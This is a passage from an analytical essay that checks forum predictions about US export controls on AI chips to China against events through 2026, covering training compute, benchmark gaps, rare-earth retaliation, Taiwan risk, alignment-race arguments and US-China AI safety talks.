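| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

Taken literally, then, gwern's forecast failed. DeepSeek-V3 used more than five times Chinchilla's compute and Qwen3 about eight times.

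DeepSeek trained V3 in just under two months on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. CodeGeeX's training run had taken about as long on three-quarters as many chips, but V3's did 50 times as much useful computation. The H800 is nearly four times as fast as the old Huawei processor used for CodeGeeX, and DeepSeek used about ten times as large a share of its chips' capacity. It did this partly by working around the slow interconnect in software. Engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and limited how many machines each token's data could go to. gwern had predicted such workarounds, though for clusters of gaming cards.

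The comparison with American companies supports gwern's view more. PaLM used about four times Chinchilla's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a hundred times as much as Qwen3-235B. The true gap between the countries may be smaller, because Alibaba has trained larger models without publishing the figures needed to estimate their compute. Even so, Chinese training runs grew but fell much further behind the largest American ones.

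### The gap in performance

Chinese models have done much better than their training compute would suggest. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), they trailed the best American models by 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had taken first place worldwide in agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks over many steps. The analysts then concluded from Moonshot's Kimi that Zhipu was no exception. Zhipu helped build CodeGeeX, and Zhilin Yang, one of that project's three team leaders, went on to found Moonshot.

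In September, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) also described China as closing the gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting good news, but Bloomberg also found that the gap was narrowing.

A percentage is hard to interpret, because a few points on a difficult benchmark can take a developer months to gain. Epoch AI measured the lag in time instead, and found that Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023. The lag could grow again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months in late November, citing the export controls, the state of Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

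China has far less hardware than you would expect from these scores. In a 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found about 75 percent of their computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China. These shares are rough because the survey covered only a minority of the world's total and Chinese owners disclose little.

### gwern's three checks

By November 2024 gwern had a different explanation for China's position. gwern's essay *The State of Chinese AI* (2024) attributes it mainly to weak demand and a lack of ambition. Companies saw little profit in AI, founders risked their own savings, and nobody wanted the political attention that had ruined the entrepreneur Jack Ma. Hundreds of thousands of H100s had probably reached China, but in small lots that no one could combine into a first-rate cluster. gwern thought, though not "too strongly", that Chinese AI would stay "just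 6 months behind" even if the sanctions ended.

One question was whether people would be reading research in English or Mandarin after six months. The papers were still in English, but that proves little, since Chinese labs publish in English too. The other question was where the result that everyone was rushing to imitate would have come from, and gwern did badly on it. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, came out in January 2025 and was imitated around the world. OpenAI had released a reasoning model first but kept its method secret, while DeepSeek published its method.

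The twelve-month test was whether the best AI data centre would be in mainland China. In November 2025 the leading sites were in the United States, including xAI's in Memphis. The eighteen-month test, due in May 2026, was whether readers used a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was "substantially, undeniably better" than any Western one. That month, Bloomberg reported that Chinese models were still 9 percent behind.

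gwern therefore passed two tests and about half of the other. They were easy tests for a pessimist, however, because China could fail all three and still be catching up quickly. The account of weak demand has aged worse. In 2026 Chinese companies wanted more computing power than they could get, and it was their government that kept the H200s out.

### What the controls contributed

A seven-month gap does not mean that the controls caused a seven-month delay, because American labs were ahead before October 2022 and have more money. Chinese labs have also had help from loopholes, stockpiles and distillation. But unless China would otherwise have overtaken the United States, the gap is a rough upper limit on how far the controls have set back its best models. On present evidence that limit is months, which counts against both aogara's "few years" and Clare's decades. The gap does not measure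 how many copies of a model China can run. In a 2025 EA Forum thread, a participant who worked on chip policy argued that with ten times the compute, the US would have ten times as many AI agents even if the models were equally good.

Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. He disputed the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, noting that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost only a few tens of millions to train. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips to build and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he argued that the controls could determine whether China had those chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei had a commercial interest in this conclusion. On LessWrong, one reader objected that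 China could steal the first such models. Another answered that China would probably lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale.

Chinese developers have said similar things about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. He explained that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Executives may find chips a convenient excuse, but in a technical paper DeepSeek also attributed its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute.

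Timing makes the effect harder still to see. In 2025 the policy researcher David Manheim argued on the EA Forum that chip policy was largely futile. Fabs take so long to build that production policy would come too late if powerful AI arrived soon, and if it arrived slowly, chips would find their way to whoever could use them most profitably. Grunewald replied that Manheim was treating several kinds of control as one:

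- **AI chips.** A buyer needs 6 to 12 months to obtain and install them, and a developer another 6 to 18 months to produce a model. A ban in 2025 could affect Chinese models by about 2027.
- **Chipmaking equipment.** A ban in 2025 would reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect models around 2030.
- **Design software and high-bandwidth memory.** These probably fall somewhere between the two.

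Manheim accepted the distinction and added a note to the post saying that it should materially change the conclusions, at least for export controls on chips. But Manheim pointed out that an effect in 2030 would not help people who expected the decisive developments before then.

DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence that the controls had failed, given Grunewald's intervals between a control and its first effect on models. The effective ban on the chips V3 used dates from October 2023, when BIS closed the H800 loophole. Adding 12 to 30 months puts the first effect between October 2024 and April 2026. DeepSeek released V3 near the start of that period, using chips from before the ban. By the same reckoning, the 2022 equipment controls should affect Chinese models only from about 2027.

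The remote-access rule could act faster, because a company that rents chips can lose access to them immediately. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. If Chinese developers that rent chips abroad slow down in 2027, that will be more direct evidence of the controls' effect than any benchmark gap.

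## Would the controls make advanced AI less dangerous?

So far the controls have probably set Chinese AI back by months at most. Forum writers cared about even a short delay because it might affect the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many worried most about alignment, the problem of getting such a system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

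### Fewer competitors and more time

aogara's case for the controls, made on LessWrong, had three steps. Alignment was more likely to succeed if an American group built AGI, because some influential Americans took the problem seriously and almost nobody in China did. Slowing China would make an American group more likely to come first, or at least give alignment research time to mature and spread to China. And export bans really could slow China. aogara believed each step but was "definitely not 100% sold" on the conclusion.

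gwern was just as hesitant. Asked whether the embargo was good or bad for existential risk, gwern first answered that it was too soon to tell, then came down on "good". Chinese AI would by default put AGI in Xi's hands, and gwern thought Chinese developers paid even less attention to safety than everyone else. But gwern expected the price in prosperity and peace to be exorbitant.

In the EA Forum thread that Clare started under the username poppinfresh, the commenter Sharmake argued that it hardly mattered which country won the race to advanced AI, because an AI that nobody could control would not act on American or Chinese values. Thomas Kwa replied that the number of competitors, their care and competence, and the risk of conflict all affect whether anyone solves alignment. Kwa added that these factors pull in different directions and did not claim to know their net effect.

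The number of competitors has not fallen. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu were all developing strong models in 2026, so an American company that paused for safety testing would still have had Chinese rivals close behind it.

### Which government cares more?

aogara had written that China "more or less does not care" about existential risk from AI. A commenter called ofer asked for evidence that the Chinese government cared less than the American one, "let alone whatever government the US will have after 2024". ofer also asked which of the two was better placed to regulate AI companies.

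aogara conceded that the answer was unclear and shifted the argument from governments to companies. OpenAI and DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, had invested seriously in safety and would gain from a policy that slowed their Chinese rivals. American politicians also seemed easier to persuade, since most people who argued about AI risk did so in English. aogara's best example was a Senate bill that would have required the president to assess global catastrophic and existential risks. China would probably be better at enforcing limits on compute, but aogara knew of no major group there that could explain to the government why it should.

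ofer found one. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published principles that called for avoiding a "malicious AI race" and for continuous research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence. On LessWrong, aogara later withdrew the claim that nobody in China took alignment seriously, having learned of two groups, Concordia Consulting and Tianxia, that promoted such work. This weakened the first step of aogara's case, and aogara drew the consequence: if bad relations slowed the spread of alignment research to China, the American policy was doing harm.

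Another participant thought the outreach was risky because it might convince Chinese leaders that AGI was very important without convincing them about safety. The participant believed this had happened to the programmer John Carmack.

ofer's remark about the government after 2024 has aged well. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 at which Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Speeches at summits are weak evidence of what a government will do, and a country that is behind has its own reasons to favour restraint. Still, they make it harder to assume that Washington is the more cautious of the two.

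### Spending the leverage

aogara's biggest doubt concerned bargaining power. As long as Chinese developers depended on American chips, the United States could threaten to withhold them unless China adopted safety standards. The October 2022 controls used up that threat to buy a single slowdown. If the critical moment came later, "this bullet will no longer be in the chamber". The trade-off therefore depended on timing. Someone who expected AGI soon would value the delay, while someone who expected it in several decades would rather keep the influence.

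By 2025 American officials were trying to rebuild the dependence. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* describes a plan to sell approved Chinese buyers chips about 18 months behind the best. This would keep them "hooked" on American technology and distract them from developing their own. Beijing had already told companies to stop buying Nvidia's H20, citing security, and Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* notes that this eased the pressure on Huawei.

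Chinese commentators disagreed about whether to buy the more powerful H200. According to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, some wanted it to speed up Chinese AI. Others warned that buying it would return China to a dependence on American chips that it had only just escaped, and that Washington could quickly withdraw its permission, as it had with the H20. Beijing refused to let most of the H200s in, which suggests that the second group prevailed.

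aogara was therefore right about the direction. The controls were probably not the only cause, because China had spent heavily on its own chip industry long before 2022 and would have tried to reduce its dependence anyway. The leverage has not disappeared either, since Chinese AI companies still want more computing power than they can get. Their government is simply less willing to let them buy it from the United States.

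### Telling China it is in a race

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, thought the controls signaled to Beijing that the US considered AI central to military power and believed it was in an arms race. He could hardly think of a better way to get China to put more money and talent into its AI plan for 2030.

Miller's experience partly undercuts this. Miller had taught online classes at a Chinese university, where many students already saw AI as central to geopolitical competition and considered learning about it something of a patriotic duty. If undergraduates believed this before October 2022, their government can't have learned much about AI's importance from the controls. Two years later, gwern still described Chinese AI companies as lacking ambition. The controls have had a clearer effect on China's chip policy, as Beijing now accepts a shortage of computing power for the sake of self-reliance.

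Commenters in the LessWrong thread also disagreed about whether China should want to race. gwern had written that, to a believer in scaling, it would be "insane" for Xi to accept defeat on chips. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, replied that a believer in scaling should expect scaling to kill everyone. He saw no reason to criticise China for not racing, which he compared to pointing a loaded gun at its own head.

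One reply was that Bensinger's conclusion also requires believing that alignment is extremely difficult. Someone who thinks scaling works and alignment is manageable can want to be first without contradiction. The commenter who had given China less than a 1 percent chance of a leading fab agreed with Bensinger. This commenter wrote that calling Xi insane was like saying Japan would have been insane not to attack Pearl Harbor after the American oil embargo, and that such a judgment made sense only if a country cared about nothing except hegemony.

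gwern answered that hegemony was Xi's avowed goal, and that one could judge whether his choices served it without sharing it. gwern didn't think that a Chinese crash programme in AI would be good for the Chinese people. This clears up the word "insane" but leaves Bensinger's main point standing. If scaling is itself the danger, controls on China deal with only part of it, because American companies go on scaling.

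### War and Taiwan

aogara thought the controls "definitely" raised the chance of war, because they were designed to prepare for one. An ordinary American strategist might accept that, since decades of trade had not made China more democratic. aogara, who put existential risk first, could not. It would probably be better to lose Taiwan, aogara wrote, than to raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.1 percentage points. Clare was less sure of the direction, because the controls might also postpone the dangerous moment when China overtakes the United States.

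gwern had a more specific fear. China had a reason to spare TSMC's fabs in Taiwan as long as it could buy what they made. Once the embargo cut China off, it had "nothing more to lose and everything to gain" from destroying them, so that nobody else could have the chips either. gwern predicted that if China tried to invade within ten years, historians would probably identify the October 2022 controls as the turning point.

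An invasion of Taiwan would almost certainly destroy TSMC's fabs, which stand above ground on the side of the island facing China. gwern thought this would set scaling back by years and possibly decades. Rebuilding would take enormous investment, a worldwide network of suppliers, and practical knowledge that engineers gain only by running a fab. Another commenter expected a smaller setback because Samsung had acquired much of the same knowledge. gwern acknowledged that destroying TSMC, though far from the ideal way to limit compute, would make a difference, unlike almost every other proposal.

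China had not invaded Taiwan by December 2026. This does not refute gwern's forecast, which runs until 2032 and concerns only what historians would say if China did invade. Chinese forces have held several large exercises around Taiwan, but the recent series began in August 2022, two months before the controls, after a visit by House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

The embargo was also less complete than gwern assumed. TSMC made Nvidia's chips for China, as well as a 3-nanometre phone processor that the Chinese company Xiaomi launched in 2025, so China still had something to lose if the fabs were destroyed. But American AI has come to depend on far more Taiwanese chips than Chinese AI does, so destroying the fabs would now hurt the United States much more. TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, which somewhat reduces the temptation to destroy the Taiwanese fabs, but most of its leading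 production is still in Taiwan.

Relations between the Chinese and US militaries have lately improved a little. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the two governments agreed at a September 2026 summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their militaries. They also agreed that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons, which weakens Clare and aogara's worry that the controls would spoil cooperation on other global risks. But the main results did not cover pandemics or dangerous pathogens, which had concerned both writers.

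### Rare earths and one-shot weapons

gwern's remark that embargoes are "one-shot weapons" rested partly on an earlier Chinese embargo. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, which go into motors, electronics and weapons. China mines and refines most of them. In 2010 it held back shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute, and Japan responded by building up stockpiles and financing an Australian producer. gwern took the episode as proof that victims find substitutes.

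China used export restrictions again in 2025, this time more successfully. It restricted rare earth exports in response to Trump's tariffs, and Wu reported that it cut supplies to the United States and other countries. In July, the United States reversed its ban on the H20. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interprets the reversal partly as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure, including the licensing of raw materials, had worked, but also mentions Nvidia's lobbying and Trump's fondness for making deals.

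A clearer case came that autumn, when BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China then announced much broader rare earth controls. After Trump and Xi met, each government suspended its new measure for a year. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to get rare earth shipments back to what it called "appropriate levels".

So an embargo that gwern thought had made itself ineffective still worked when the same country used it 15 years later. gwern may yet be right about the long run, since new mines and refineries take years to build. But "one-shot" is too strong, because how long an embargo works depends on how hard the product is to replace. This is true of the chip controls too. After four years, China can do without the H20 but still cannot make enough AI chips to match the United States.

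aogara had anticipated this kind of retaliation in 2022, suggesting that China might answer with export controls in other sectors. Few people in the threads considered what would follow from it, namely that Beijing could use a chokepoint of its own to bargain the chip controls down.

### Compute governance for other people's reasons

Some people on the forums wanted to limit compute to slow AI everywhere, and they saw the controls as a test of this approach. In a quick take (a short, informal post), Heramb called the controls a step in the right direction and became more confident that compute governance could have a large effect. But Heramb worried that American policymakers wanted to curb China's technology and win a trade war and were not considering a pause on AI, and expected them eventually to split from people who cared about safety. In 2022, a LessWrong commenter had argued that anyone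 who hoped limits on compute would reduce existential risk had to explain how they would convince China that the limits were more than a ploy to cripple its industry.

Others suspected that the two camps were closer than this suggests. In May 2023 the socialist magazine Jacobin published *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, which claimed that longtermists were "key players" in the decision to impose the controls. Longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, is common among effective altruists. Much of the article's evidence concerned the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that a large effective altruist funder helped to start. Jason Matheny had led CSET before working in the Biden White House, and Saif Khan had argued for chip controls at CSET before joining the National Security Council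 in 2021.

This shows that supporters of the policy had access to the people making it, but not who persuaded whom. The military reasons BIS gave would have appealed to many officials who had never heard of longtermism.

On the EA Forum, one commenter accepted in a detailed reply that CSET had been a major contributor and that rising tension was a real concern. But he or she rejected the claim that the controls had wrecked global supply chains, arguing that China had about 10 percent or less of the chip market and that most fabs elsewhere had spare capacity. Other members debated whether Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired the national AI commission, counted as a longtermist. One thought this hardly mattered, because if influential people did harm in the name of AI risk, the movement should judge its own effects less favorably.

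### Does supporting controls mean accepting an arms race?

The argument returned after November 2024, when a congressional commission proposed a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One EA Forum member called export controls a declaration of hostility that was enough to start an arms race. The member argued that the controls force the US and Chinese economies apart, leaving each side with less to lose from racing, and concluded that policy specialists who supported them must find an arms race acceptable. Another member would not go that far but had thought at the time that the controls would make racing worse. This member had also come to doubt the movement's later policy work after seeing effective altruists celebrate the controls as a success.

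CSET had defenders, one of whom remembered it as a force for restraint that had published research showing Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed. By this participant's account, some supporters of the controls liked them because they held China back without speeding up the United States. That distinction matters because arms races usually involve both sides building faster, though Beijing had little reason to be reassured by it.

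The underlying disagreement was about whether a Chinese victory in an AI race would be as bad as humanity losing control of AI. One participant argued that pushing for a race was wrong even if there was only a 5 percent chance that alignment was hard. Another explained that many policy people disagreed because they thought a world run by an AI with the Chinese government's values would be about as bad as one in which humanity lost control. Someone who believes this will accept a 5 percent risk of catastrophe to avoid a more than 5 percent chance of a Chinese victory. If a Chinese victory were only a tenth as bad as losing control, the chance of it would have to exceed 50 percent to justify the same risk. In a further reply, a commenter called it unreasonable to equate the two outcomes, since China's values presumably include people being alive and having mostly good experiences.

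When Trump agreed to allow H200 sales, alesziegler asked in a quick take whether this might be good for humanity. If superintelligence was near, alesziegler reasoned, the world needed an international pause, which required trust that hostile measures would destroy. If it was far off, the controls weakened a deterrent to military aggression. Countries avoided aggression partly because they didn't want to become pariah states such as Russia, for which severe trade restrictions had been reserved, but the United States had now imposed such a restriction on a country it otherwise treated as normal.

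alesziegler later suggested, as a tentative thesis, that China was unlikely to accept a subordinate position in AI, so an agreement to pause or stop would probably have to set the same ceiling for both countries. The further behind China was, the more the United States would have to give up by signing. alesziegler suggested that this might be why nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

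In the replies, alesziegler proposed that the United States should first offer China a regulatory framework and impose controls only if China refused. The other participant doubted that easing controls unilaterally would make such an agreement more likely, and thought that doing so would leave the United States worse off if the two countries never reached one. alesziegler agreed that controls helped if the plan was for the United States to win, but feared they would "poison the well" for negotiations. Recent diplomacy partly supports both views. The two countries have begun to talk with the controls in place, so the controls have not prevented all dialogue, but the countries have not come close to negotiating a limit on AI.

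### Talks without a trade

The United States has not publicly obtained any safety commitment from China in exchange for access to chips, but it has asked for money. After arranging to take a share of H20 revenue, it set terms for the H200 that, according to CNAS (2026), amount to a 25 percent export fee. The rule also caps each chip's sales to China at half its US sales, which would still allow almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalent.

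Talks on AI safety have proceeded separately. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called a September 2026 meeting the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024. Days after the September meeting, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold another exchange by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

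Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

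alesziegler had wondered whether Trump would become more open to regulation once the congressional elections of 3 November were over. At Shenzhen on 19 November he was still warning against it. The leaders did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said the next day, in remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting, with no public offer to relax them in return for safety measures.
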